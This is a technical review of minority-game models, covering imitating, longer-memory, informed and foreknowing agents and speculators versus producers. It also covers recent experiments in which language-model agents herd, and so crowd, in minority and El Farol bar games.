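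A potential imitator sees the accumulated wealth of its left-hand neighbour but not that neighbour's strategies. If the neighbour is richer, the imitator copies the neighbour's move in that round and pays it a fee, usually 5% of what the imitator earns. Otherwise, it uses its own best strategy. All agents compete to be in the minority of the whole population.

The neighbour may also be copying the agent to its left, so a run of imitators can follow one agent at its head, and the whole group acts as a single player. The number of agents who copied grew during the game and settled slightly below pN, because some potential imitators always had a poorer neighbour.

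Slanina varied p at memories of 5, 6 and 7, all in the crowded region for this population. In each case volatility fell as p rose from zero, reached a minimum and then increased. The share of imitators that minimised volatility was smaller for longer memories. At m = 7, a population of only potential imitators had clearly higher volatility than one without any.

A rough calculation, which is not Slanina's, shows why there is a best share. Suppose the agents form groups of equal size g. The game then has N/g players, so the number of histories per player rises from z to gz. Each group moves g agents at once. If v(z) is the volatility of the standard game, the volatility with groups is

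σ²/N = g × v(gz).

Grouping therefore moves a crowded population to the right along the standard curve, towards its minimum at z ≈ 0.34, and multiplies the value of v on the curve by g. If the groups are too large, the population moves past the minimum, where v rises again while g keeps growing. If nearly all potential imitators copy, the average group has about 1/(1 − p) members, which gives the following estimates for 1,001 agents.

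| Memory m | Histories per agent z | Group size that reaches the minimum | Corresponding share p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 10.6 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 5.3 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.128 | 2.7 | 0.62 |

Real groups vary in size, so the shares are only rough estimates, but they fall as memory increases, as in the simulations. The formula also agrees with the change in Slanina's whole curve, whose lowest point moved to smaller z and became higher as p rose.

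Caridi and Ceva's informed agents also move the volatility minimum to a smaller z, but they lower the minimum too, because their choices offset part of the crowd's. Slanina's imitators reduce the number of independent decisions without opposing other agents. This lowers volatility when the population is too large for its memory, but not below the standard game's minimum.

Imitation also sorted rich and poor agents, who were scattered at first, into long separate stretches. When agents' roles were fixed, the poor stretches lasted for the whole game. Slanina, in *Harms and benefits from social imitation*, then let agents switch between the two roles at a small constant rate. This broke up the large poor stretches, and the gap between rich and poor across the whole population grew more slowly. But average wealth also grew more slowly, and wealth differences between neighbours became larger.

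He treats differences in wealth between neighbours as a measure of social tension, since agents see only the wealth of the agent beside them. At a fee of 5%, tension first increased with the share of imitators and fell below its starting value only when nearly everyone was a potential imitator. At a fee of 1%, there was no initial increase. When the fee is high, the share of imitators that minimises volatility can be close to the share that maximises tension.

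## Subsets with longer records, finer records or foreknowledge

Slanina's imitators and Caridi and Ceva's informed agents learn about neighbouring agents. Other models give some agents better information about the whole population: a longer record of winning sides, the exact attendance in past rounds, or the result of the round in progress. These agents often win more than the others, but the population does not always share out the winning places better as a result.

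If 101 agents are about to split 25 to 76, up to 25 agents on the larger side can switch and win, and each switch adds a winner. If they are about to split 50 to 51, the smaller side is already as large as it can be, so an informed agent can win more often only if someone else wins less often. An informed agent's gain therefore also benefits the population when informed agents take winning places that would have stayed empty and are too few to overfill them.

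### Agents with longer memories

In the simplest case, one agent remembers one more round than everyone else. Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, put an agent with m = 4 among agents with m = 3. In their version of the game, each agent on the smaller side gains the difference in numbers between the two sides, and each agent on the larger side loses the same amount.

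When z was below about 0.25, the agent with the longer memory did better than average, and when z was small enough it made a profit. At these values, the crowd's alternation leaves a pattern that only longer tables can capture. At larger z, the agent did worse than the others because its tables had twice as many rows. This amounts to playing at twice the z, which is a handicap where z is already too high. Remembering two or more extra rounds did not help further at small z, because the number of rows grows faster than the useful information.

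In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues varied how many of 101 agents had the longer memory and averaged 32 runs for each mix. Each agent had seven strategies and a memory m of either 3 or 6. With two strategies per agent, m = 6 is the best memory for a population of this size. With seven, the critical value of z rises to about 2.8, so a population with m = 6 is still crowded, though less so than one with m = 3.

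| Agents with m = 6 | Success rate of the m = 6 group | Success rate of the m = 3 group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 40 | Above 50% | As in a pure m = 3 population | Improves as the m = 6 group grows |
| About 40 to 55 | Above 50% | Starts to rise | Still improving |
| About 55 to 65 | Below 50% | Rising | Best at about 65 |
| More than 65 | Below 50% | Rises to the level of the m = 6 group | Gets worse |

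In the first row, the agents with longer memories win more than half of their rounds without making the others worse off, so both they and the population as a whole gain. In the third row, the population performs best, but the agents with longer memories win no more than half of their rounds. If agents could choose to acquire the longer memory, the number who would benefit from it would therefore differ from the number that is best for the population.

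As a control, Johnson and colleagues replaced the record with a random string of six results each round and showed the agents with m = 3 only the last three. The m = 3 group won about as often as before, but the m = 6 group always won less than half of its rounds, and no mixed population did better than the better of the two pure ones. Cavagna had found that a random record works as well as a real one when all agents have the same memory. In a mixed population, the real record matters because it contains patterns that the agents with short memories create but cannot use.

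There is also a simpler reason for a mix to waste less. If two halves of a population crowd independently of each other, the variance of attendance is half of what it would be if everyone crowded together. With x for the share of agents with m = 3, Johnson and colleagues estimated the success rate as

½ − √(C₃²x² + C₆²(1 − x)²),

where C₃ and C₆ measure how strongly each group crowds. Johnson and Hui later showed how to calculate these constants from the sizes of the crowds and anticrowds.

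The estimate peaks at x ≈ 0.18 with a success rate of 0.428. These two numbers imply rates of about 0.42 for a pure m = 6 population and 0.33 for a pure m = 3 one, so the best mix produces less than one more winner per round than the pure m = 6 population. The simulated peak was higher and occurred at x ≈ 0.35. The formula also does not distinguish between real and random records, so it cannot explain why the peak disappeared in the control.

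The peak became flatter when agents had fewer strategies, and with two strategies Johnson and colleagues could not detect one. Even then, a small group with m = 6 won more than half of its rounds. Both results are consistent with the number of winning places left empty. With two strategies each, 101 agents with m = 6 already coordinate well, so replacing some of them with agents who crowd more does not improve coordination. The few agents with long memories still have an advantage because they play against a crowded majority.

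An agent can also hold strategies of both lengths. In *Competitive Advantage for Multiple-Memory Strategies in an Artificial Market*, Mitman, Choe and Johnson gave every agent 16 strategies, some with m = 3 and some with m = 6. Whatever the proportion of the two lengths, this population did at least as well as a mix of agents who each used only one length. It did best when each agent had three of the longer strategies, and three remained the best number for any total between 7 and 100 strategies per agent. The advantage over a pure m = 6 population again disappeared when the records were random.

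Individual agents who kept to one memory length won more than those who switched between lengths. Among agents with 16 strategies, those who relied on the long tables did better, while among agents with three, those who mostly used their short table did better. This was so although a pure population with m = 6 does better than one with m = 3.

### Agents who see the exact attendance

The standard record gives the winning side but not how many agents chose each side. Sasidevan (2015), in *Effect of detailed information in Minority Game*, gave all agents the exact attendance on side A in each of the last m rounds. A strategy then assigns a side to every possible sequence of attendances.

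For large populations the best memory was always m = 2, with a volatility of about 0.125, half the coin-toss level. With m = 1, volatility rose above the coin-toss level once there were more than about 400 agents, and with m = 3 it approached that level from below. This is because attendance rarely differs from N/2 by more than about √N, so only about √N different values occur, which makes roughly N^(m/2) different records. At m = 2 this number grows in proportion to the population, so the number of records per agent stays the same. In the standard game, memory has to grow with the population to keep this ratio constant.

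Giving all agents the same random number between 0 and N instead of the true attendance lowered volatility further, to about 0.09 at m = 1. The agents coordinated better than they did with accurate information because the random numbers spread over the whole range, so they used more rows of their tables.

Sasidevan, Kushal and Sinha (2016), in *When Big Data Fails!*, mixed the two kinds of agent in a population of 255. Coarse-record agents saw which side won, and fine-record agents saw the exact attendance. Each round adds one bit to the coarse record and eight bits to the fine record.

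To compare how well the two records predict the next winner, they used two measures. H₁ is the squared difference between ½ and the probability that A wins next, given the sequence of past winners, averaged over sequences. H₂ is the same for sequences of past attendances. Each is 0 if the record gives no clue and ¼ if it always determines the next winner. Unlike H, they depend only on how often each side wins, not on the size of the gap between the sides.

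In a population of coarse-record agents with short memories, H₁ was zero and H₂ was not. We can see why in a large standard game with m = 1. The agents split nearly evenly in half of the rounds. In the other half, 75% of them choose the losing side if only the current history has an odd count, and 69% if both histories do. We can calculate the chance that the winning side wins again by working through the possible sequences of rounds.

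| Attendance on the losing side | Share of rounds | Chance that the winning side wins again |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | ½ | 3/8 |
| About 69% | ¼ | 3/4 |
| About 75% | ¼ | 1/2 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the shares, is exactly ½. Someone who knows only which side won the last round has no basis for a prediction, so H₁ is zero for records of one round. Someone who knows the attendance can bet on the same side after a 69% crowd and on the other side after a near-even split. H₂ is

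¼ × (¼)² + ½ × (⅛)² ≈ 0.023,

and this agent would win about 62% of its rounds. In the simulations, a single fine-record agent among coarse-record agents with short memories did clearly better than the rest.

More surprisingly, the reverse also happened, and a single coarse-record agent beat a population of fine-record agents with m = 1. In that population, the last winner alone does not help predict the next one, but the last two or more winners do. The fine-record agents cannot use this because their tables do not cover a sequence of winners. The lone agent did best with m = 2, the shortest memory that includes the pattern. A longer record contains more information, but there are 16 possible tables at m = 2 and 65,536 at m = 4, so an agent with two random tables is much less likely to hold a good one at m = 4.

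This advantage disappeared when the fine-record agents had m = 2, the memory at which they coordinate best. With longer memories they chose as if at random, which left nothing to predict.

Sasidevan and colleagues then varied the share of each type. When the coarse-record agents had short memories, the fine-record agents did best if they were very rare. As their number grew, their winnings fell until they did worse than the coarse-record agents. Each type could gain from the other's crowding only while it had too few agents to form a crowd of its own.

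The rarer type no longer had an advantage when the coarse-record agents had a longer memory, of 6 or more, and the fine-record agents had a memory of 2. The fine-record agents did best when almost everyone was of their type, and the coarse-record agents won more as their own share increased. Both types coordinate well among themselves at roughly these memory lengths, so an agent is better off among many of its own kind, and the gains of each type and of the whole population rise and fall together.

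Knowing the exact attendance can help agents much more if they do not use fixed tables. For example, if 76 of 101 agents are on the crowded side, each of them could switch with probability 25/76. About 25 would switch, give or take four, and the next split would be close to even. The agents could then repeat this with the smaller gap. According to *Local and global optimization in Parallel Minority Games* (2026), agents who randomise in this general way can reach the most even split possible in a time of order log log N, which hardly grows with the population, but they need to know the size of the gap.

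### Agents who know what others will do

Challet and colleagues also let one agent, the "spy", learn in advance which side the majority of a fixed group of agents would choose, much as a broker sees clients' orders before executing them. The spy keeps two sets of scores for its strategies, one for when the group favours A and one for when it favours B.

With 101 agents and a group of three, the spy won more than the average agent at every value of z except the critical one. Watching just one agent out of 1,001 gave the spy a large advantage in the crowded region. The spy learns from its scores how to respond to the group, whereas Caridi and Ceva's informed agents have a rule telling them to oppose it. At the critical value, results have no lasting tendency to repeat or reverse after a given history, so the extra scores do not help.

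Private information can have a different effect when it concerns an outside event rather than the players' moves. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* describes a market model in which each agent receives its own partial signal about such an event. In that model, agents relied most on their private signals at the transition between the predictable and unpredictable regions.

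The extreme form of foreknowledge is knowing the winning side. In *Quantifying a certain "advantage law"*, de Almeida and Menche combined 101 normal agents, each with two strategies, with a few agents who always join the winning side. They tried two versions and averaged 200 runs for each setting.

- In the first, the side loses if the newcomers push the number of agents on it above the number of places. Volatility was higher than in the standard game with 4, 6 or 10 such agents. With 10, it was above the coin-toss level for every memory length, and the dip in the curve was gone.
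- In the second, the newcomers always share the reward with the normal agents on that side. With 5, 10 or 20 of them, volatility fell somewhat at short memories but was above the coin-toss level at long ones.

De Almeida and Menche attribute the harm to the normal agents' lost rewards. This cannot be the whole explanation, because normal agents choose between their strategies by virtual points, not by the rewards they have earned. The direct effect on attendance is a more likely cause. In each round, the foreknowing agents all choose the same side, so they form a crowd without an anticrowd. If the normal agents split 25 to 76, adding ten foreknowing agents makes it 35 to 76, a small improvement. If the normal agents split 50 to 51, adding ten makes it 60 to 51, a larger imbalance.

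Agents who watch their neighbours have less combined effect as the crowd they oppose shrinks, while ten agents with foreknowledge always add ten to one side. In Caridi and Ceva's model, if three quarters of the population intend to join one side, most informed agents go to the other. If intentions are evenly divided, different informed agents see their neighbours lean different ways, so the informed agents divide evenly. An informed agent who switches also leaves the crowded side, which narrows the gap by two, whereas an added agent narrows it by one.

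The size of the harm depends on how it is measured, however. De Almeida and Menche measured the squared distance of attendance from N/2, where N is the number of normal agents, and they do not state whether attendance includes the newcomers. Suppose it does, and 101 normal agents toss coins before ten newcomers join the smaller side. The average squared distance from 50.5 rises from about 25, the coin-toss level, to about 35. Measured from 55.5, half of the enlarged population, it falls to about 10, because the newcomers usually make the split more even. Their simulations are therefore good evidence that agents with foreknowledge spoil a nearly even split, but weaker evidence that they always waste places. A separate measure of how well the population distributed its resources did fall in both versions at m = 8.

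### Speculators and producers

In all of these models, better-informed agents need others who behave predictably. Challet and colleagues made this dependence explicit by dividing the population into speculators and producers. Speculators are the normal agents of the minority game, who switch between strategies. Producers always follow a single strategy, like firms that use a market to buy materials or insure against price changes and do not try to time their trades.

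Payoffs again equal the difference in numbers between the sides. In a market without speculators, a producer loses one unit per round on average because it adds one to its own side. Producers' tables are fixed, so the same side is less crowded whenever a given history occurs. Speculators move to that side, which evens the split and reduces the producers' losses. Once speculators have removed every such regularity, producers lose nothing on average.

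Whether speculators profit depends on the number of producers per possible history. In a simulation with 641 speculators and m = 8 (256 histories), speculators lost money when there were few producers, and lost less as more joined. Past a critical number of producers, the speculators could no longer remove all the regularities, and producers began to lose. Speculators made a profit on average only when there were even more producers. In the exact solution for speculators who hold two opposite strategies, an average profit requires at least 1.87 producers per history, or about 480 at m = 8. With a quarter of a producer per history, speculators lost on average no matter how many speculators there were.

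The same dependence limits what an agent can gain from extra strategies. In the crowded region without producers, no number of extra strategies of the same length brings a profit. Above the critical value, where the record partly predicts the outcome, an agent in a game without producers would need more than 750 strategies to profit, even if it always played the best of them. An agent that switches between strategies in the usual way would need about 2,400, although its virtual scores would show a profit with only nine. With enough producers, an agent can profit with a moderate number of strategies.

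Speculators' gains usually shrink as more of them compete for the same regularities. Challet, Chessa and colleagues, in *From Minority Games to real markets*, calculated the effect of adding one speculator or one producer to a market with as many producers as histories. Another producer makes the next result easier to predict and increases the producers' losses. Another speculator makes it harder to predict, increases the unpredictable part of the fluctuations and reduces the producers' losses. Close to the critical point, another speculator also raises the payoff of the speculators already there.

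Speculators therefore prefer a predictable market, while producers prefer one without regularities that others can exploit. Together the two groups always lose an amount equal to the variance of the difference between the sides, so any profit the speculators make comes from the producers. The producers still lose less than they would without speculators, which is why Challet and colleagues call the relation a symbiosis.

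This mutual benefit lasts only while the number of speculators stays in proportion to the number of producers. In the standard game no speculator can leave, so a large population keeps crowding long after the profits have gone. Challet, Marsili and Zhang therefore tried a version in which a speculator plays only if one of its strategies has a positive score. The number of active speculators rose with the number of producers, the game stayed just above the critical point, and the producers' losses were extremely small. When speculators could stay out, their pursuit of their own profit kept the population close to its best state.

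A smaller group of capable learners can also remove the clues from the public record. In *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, Galla and De Martino (2007) had a share q of the agents learn by the standard rule while the others used altered rules. In one version, the others counted their own move more than once when they scored their strategies. In another, each had its own threshold for how many agents on a side were too many. When q was zero, the record always contained some clue to the next result. For any q above zero, the clues disappeared once the population was large enough relative to the number of histories.

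The number of agents who can still adjust explains this result. For the record to give no clue, the average difference between the sides must be zero after each of the 2^m histories, which sets 2^m conditions. Agents who always play the same strategy cannot help meet them. At the critical value of the standard game, z = 0.3374, about 66% of the agents are frozen in this way, and the 34% who still switch equal the histories in number. If only a share q of the agents learn by the standard rule, only the switching agents in that group can help meet the conditions, so a smaller q requires a larger population.

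Galla and De Martino call these learners "optimal" because they make the game informationally efficient. This does not make it collectively efficient.

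## Language-model agents in the same game

The agents in the models so far follow lookup tables or simple rules that their designers wrote. Since 2025, several groups have replaced them with language models, which read a description of the situation and choose for themselves. Such an agent can have an advantage over its rivals because it runs on a stronger model while reading the same public record, or because it sees something the others do not. Chong and colleagues tested the effect of a stronger model. Experiments on private information are further from Caridi and Ceva's model.

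### A stronger model with the same information

Chong and colleagues ran a minority game with 11 agents, some using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest using the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In every round, each agent received the rules, the last three winning sides (m = 3), its own choices and results in those rounds, and its total score. It wrote up to three sentences of reasoning, which no other agent saw, and then named a side. Agents gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. They did not know which model the others used.

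Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50. There were eight histories and 11 agents, so z is 0.73. Agents with lookup tables do not crowd at that value, so any crowding must come from how the models choose.

The analysis starts from the two groups' leans. After a given history, suppose each weaker agent picks a certain side with probability ½ + ε. Its lean towards that side, the probability of choosing it minus the probability of choosing the other, is 2ε. Each stronger agent recognises the lean and picks the opposite side with probability q, so it leans the other way by 2q − 1. If a share f of the population runs the stronger model, the two groups cancel when

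(1 − f) × 2ε = f × (2q − 1),

which gives the threshold

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

In Caridi and Ceva's model, the leans of the two groups also cancel, but near one half, because both groups lean about equally strongly. In the language-model games, the weaker agents hardly leaned at all. Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 from games with only weaker agents, and q at 0.737 from games with a single stronger one. These estimates give leans of 0.078 and 0.474, which cancel at f* = 0.14, or between one and two stronger agents out of 11.

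Below f*, the weaker agents' choices determine which side is crowded, and the stronger agents profit by avoiding it. Two predictions are possible for larger shares.

- **Herding.** Every stronger agent keeps following the same rule. Together they become the majority on the side they choose, and they lose. In a very large population, their advantage over the weaker agents jumps from 2q − 1 + 2ε to the same amount below zero.
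- **Sharing.** The stronger agents divide themselves so that just enough of them take the emptier side. The split is then even, so they gain what the weaker agents lose, which comes to 2ε(1 − f)/f for each of them. Since each weaker agent loses 2ε, the advantage is 2ε/f. It shrinks as f grows but stays positive.

The sharing result does not depend on the reliability q, so once there are enough stronger agents to fill the smaller side, an even better model gains them nothing. Sharing also requires some stronger agents to lose in each round, and the rules don't determine which ones.

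The table compares the measured advantage, in points per round, with exact calculations for 11 agents. The last column is a control, explained below.

| Stronger agents | Share f | Games played | Measured advantage | Herding | Sharing | Shared rule that ignores the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 3 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 3 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
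| 3 | 0.27 | 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 2 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The results are close to the herding prediction at every share. An advantage of 0.11 points means a win rate about 5.5 percentage points higher, but the lone stronger agent lost more often than it won. When there were six stronger agents, they won about 27% of their rounds.

Groups of agents that all run the same model show the same problem. Eleven agents tossing coins would each win about 38% of their rounds. Eleven weaker agents did about as well (37%), but 11 stronger agents won only 30%.

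Chong and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.13, close to the predicted 0.14, but this agreement is weak evidence. They defined the threshold as the share at which the advantage falls to 0.05, and a cut-off of zero would have given 0.17. The prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The lone stronger agent's advantage is smaller than its standard error of 0.13, and the weaker agents' lean is barely distinguishable from zero. The loss with six stronger agents is better supported, because it was large in both games (−0.25 and −0.41).

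That loss does not show that the stronger model can predict the crowd's choices. In the control calculation, the stronger agents share a rule that opposes the weaker agents' lean after half of the histories, so the rule is unrelated to what the crowd does. The calculation predicts −0.28 at six stronger agents, almost the same as herding, because six of the 11 agents acting together are the majority whichever side they choose.

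More direct measures are inconclusive. The stronger agents opposed the crowd's lean in 54% of their choices, compared with 60% under herding and 50% under the control.

### Volatility and correlated choices

Volatility was 0.25 with no stronger agents, exactly the coin-toss level. It was 0.22 with one stronger agent, 0.24 with two or three, 0.40 with six and 0.65 with all 11. With six, herding predicts about 0.36 and sharing predicts about 0.13.

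The rise follows from the correlation between the stronger agents' choices, so it is not separate evidence of herding. If all N agents run the same model, choose each side equally often overall, and have an average correlation of ρ between any two agents' choices, then

σ²/N = ¼ × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

In the games with 11 stronger agents, ρ was 0.16, which gives the observed volatility of 0.65. The effect of even a small correlation grows with the population. If ρ stayed at 0.16 among 101 agents, volatility would be 4.25, higher than in the standard game with a memory of one round. Nobody has reported a minority game with that many language models, and the correlation might change with the number of agents.

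Private randomness should reduce this correlation. In a second set of games, Chong and colleagues gave every agent its own random number between 0 and 1 each round, which it could use or ignore. In theory, stronger agents who sometimes toss a coin instead of following their rule lean less, so more of them can play before they become the majority. To keep an advantage at share f, they must toss the coin with a probability of at least

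1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f).

With the estimates above, that is about 26% of rounds for two stronger agents, 56% for three and 86% for six. A fixed rate only moves the point at which the advantage reverses.

The random numbers did not restore the advantage, which was −0.04 with one stronger agent, −0.04 with two, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six (from a single game). The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three.

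Few agents seem to have used the number to randomize their choices. The stronger agents' choices matched the rule "A if the number is below one half" 58% of the time and the weaker agents' choices matched it 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The weaker agents also received numbers, and their behaviour changed too, with volatility in games of only weaker agents falling from 0.25 to 0.17. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of randomness on the stronger agents.

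### Why copies of one model choose alike

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can make the collective outcome worse even when the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker alone. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example in which two firms use AI to screen the same job applicants. If one system reads CVs and the other reads cover letters, 73% of each firm's new employees are highly productive. If both read the same document, they make the same mistakes, and the figure falls to 69%.

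The losses from monoculture depend on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds these losses in one class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. The minority game is a harsher case because agents lose by making the same choice as most others.

Ballestero and colleagues also tested whether language models can give different answers when rewarded for doing so. They asked pairs of agents open questions, such as naming a city. In one condition any valid answer earned a reward, in another the two answers had to match, and in a third they had to differ. When the answers had to differ, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, on average across 16 models, compared with 4% for pairs of people.

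The models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, so misunderstanding the task does not fully explain why their answers matched. Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself had little effect. Pairing different models, giving the agents different personas or raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) reduced agreement, but even at extreme temperatures the models were worse than people at giving different answers.

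Stronger models may do better at this. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a single round and told each that the other was a copy. They scored the worst possible joint result as −1, the worst equilibrium in which both players behave alike as 0, and the best possible joint result as 1. In games that reward different choices, several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two strongest models in the study, scored above 0 in nearly every type of game.

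This result may not carry over to larger groups. In games with four to six agents, 8 of the 11 smaller models scored below 0 when the agents had to avoid overcrowding one of two options. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two strongest models in those games because of the cost.

Different models can also make correlated choices. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainder was correlated between models, more strongly for pairs with higher scores on general benchmarks. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

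In simulated markets, adding language-model traders kept the price closer to the true value when their information was sound. When every trader received the same false commentary, the price error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of random traders. Agreement in such a market is harmful only if the shared view is wrong, but in a minority game even a correct shared view fails when agents act on it together, because they become the majority.

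### Sensing other agents' groups

The Chong experiment varied the model and kept the information the same. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Neil Johnson, who helped develop crowd-anticrowd theory, varied whether agents could sense one another's groups. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve C of them at once, with C between 1 and 6. If at most C agents requested it, they won; otherwise, the other agents won. At C = 3, this is the minority game.

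The agents ran small, older language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. A round worked as follows.

1. Each model read the numbers of agents who had made requests in recent rounds and assigned probabilities to the next number.
2. Separate code, which knew C, added up the model's probabilities for all numbers up to C. The sum F is the forecast chance that there will be room.
3. Each agent had a disposition d between 0 and 1. It made a request with probability dF + (1 − d)(1 − F), so an agent with d = 1 followed the forecast and one with d = 0 did the opposite.

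Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, and the last two differ only in sensing. At level 4, the agents ran different models and adjusted their dispositions by small random steps. At level 5, agents also joined others with similar dispositions, built up loyalty to their group when it did well, and moved to another when their loyalty ran low. Each setting had 20 games of 500 rounds, and the two levels used the same random seeds.

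When the resource was scarce, sensing reduced overload, which is the share of rounds in which demand exceeded capacity. With seven agents and room for two, overload fell by 11.9 percentage points. The paper reports the same figure for 15 agents with room for six, so one of the two may be an error. When the resource was plentiful, sensing raised overload, for example by 8.9 points with 15 agents and room for ten. The effect changed sign when capacity was about half the number of agents.

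Johnson's explanation is based on group sizes. The seven agents usually formed two groups of three with opposite dispositions, plus a single agent. If each group moves as a block, the variance of demand scales with 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with up to 7² = 49 if all seven moved together. Smaller blocks cause smaller surges in demand, which helps when there is little room. With plenty of room, the agents at level 4 acted more independently, and their demand fluctuated less than the blocks' demand.

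In this experiment, a layer of code outside the language models did the sensing, formed the groups and changed the agents' behaviour. The models only produced forecasts from the record of past demand. Johnson leaves open whether such agents would form groups without this code. Every agent at level 5 had the layer, so the experiment does not show what happens when only some agents have it.

Overload is also a different measure from collective efficiency. With room for one agent, the system at level 5 was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet the agents who followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, mostly by holding back. When capacity C was below half the number of agents N, overload was lowest in the simplest population, where each agent made a request at random with probability C/N.

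### Larger models in the bar problem

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put larger commercial models in a similar game. They ran 43 games with three or four agents, each of which was given the capacity, the number of players and a personality, such as cautious or optimistic. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents tossing coins would overload it in 31.25%. The games also differed in personalities and in how the agents randomised, so Mori and Johnson caution that the gap between larger and smaller models may not be due to size.

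Their games with three agents and room for one are three-player minority games. When all three agents had instructions to do the opposite of what they expected most people to do, they overloaded the resource in 70% of rounds. Agents who each requested it at random with probability one third would overload it in 26%. Contrarians reduce crowding only while they are a minority, and here all three agents were contrarians.

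Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, gave agents local communication instead of a scoring rule. Twenty agents running GPT-4o moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could send messages to agents within five squares. The bar became uncomfortable with 12 or more agents inside, and only those inside were told this. The prompt set no goal. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the threshold.

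The agents responded to crowding. Inside the bar, they stayed where they were 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. The study has no payoffs and no comparison with agents choosing at random, so it does not show how well the agents shared the bar.

### Extra information for only some agents

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given extra information to only some of the language-model agents in a minority game. The closest is in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), which varied a network where each link let one agent see another's past moves. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, played 20 rounds of a bar game. The payoff for going to the bar was 10 if fewer than seven agents went and −2 otherwise, and the payoff for staying home was 1. Every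 agent knew the previous round's attendance.

The table gives the group's total earnings, averaged over 12 runs, with later rounds counting slightly less.

| Links between agents | Total earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 192 |
| 25 | 196 |
| 70 | 154 |
| 90 (everyone sees everyone) | 125 |

A few links made little difference to earnings, but many links reduced them. Ilami and Heydari attribute the decline to agents reacting in similar ways to the same moves, so that their attendance rose and fell together. All the groups did badly. Under the game's payoffs, ten agents who never left home would earn about 128, and ten who decided by coin toss about 510. The results therefore show how links affect agents that already coordinate much worse than chance.

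Ilami and Heydari also arranged 40 links in different patterns. A network with a few very well-connected agents earned 163, compared with 124 when every agent had the same number of links. Two tight groups joined by a narrow bridge earned the least, 110. The first comparison suggests that uneven information may be better than even information, but the links ran in both directions, so the well-connected agents saw more and were also more visible to others. The study does not compare the well-connected agents' earnings with those of the other agents.

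Two other experiments did give agents unequal information, but in markets where the aim is not to be in the minority. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another on a random event for 40 rounds. One copy saw an accurate signal about the event, and the other two saw signals that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. The best-informed copy ended up with nearly all the money in at least four of the five runs. The signals were about an outside event, so acting on them did not make them less accurate, whereas informed agents in a minority game change the outcome they are trying to predict.

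The other experiment, in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), used an auction market in which all agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. Some versions also gave the exact figures to one side or both. For all four models tested, sellers received a smaller share of the gains when only buyers had the exact figures and a larger share when only sellers did. Giving both sides the figures reduced the total gains for the GPT models and Grok but increased them for Gemini.

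## How far the result carries to people, markets and traffic

Caridi and Ceva let some agents see their neighbours' plans to make the agents more realistic, but their result depends on rules that few traders or drivers face. Informed agents see true intentions, revise once, pay nothing for the information, and choose between two sides with equal room. The rough balance calculation that put the turning point near p = 0.53 also suggests what happens when some of these rules change.

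### What the result assumes

In the model, an informed agent sees its neighbours' intentions without error. If each intention instead had a one-in-five chance of being reported as its opposite, because the neighbour lied or made a mistake, informed agents would oppose the crowd less reliably. When 75% of agents intended to join the old winning side, an informed agent would see only 65% doing so, and the balance point would rise from 0.53 to about 0.65. If half of the reports were false, the informed agents could never outweigh the crowd, and the old winner would keep losing whatever the share of informed agents.

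The temptation to lie is weaker in larger groups, because changing one neighbour's move changes the winner only if the other agents are exactly tied. When everyone tosses a coin, such a tie occurs in about 25% of rounds with 11 agents and about 1.3% with 3,721.

The single round of revision matters more. When everyone is informed, the first revision cuts the share on the old winning side from 75% to about 21%. If the agents revised again in response to the new plans, roughly nine in ten would go back to that side. The crowded side would therefore depend on whether the agents revised an odd or an even number of times. Traders and drivers revise at different moments, so the later ones can see what the earlier ones have done. Fagiolo and Valente's agents did well with this kind of staggering, in which only a fifth on average could change sides in a round, but they played a different game.

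Caridi and Ceva used a grid with four neighbours per agent. The balance calculation depends only on the number of neighbours, not on the shape of the network, so it is easy to repeat for other numbers of neighbours.

| Neighbours per agent | Informed share at which the two pulls cancel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.45 |
| Very many | 0.33 |

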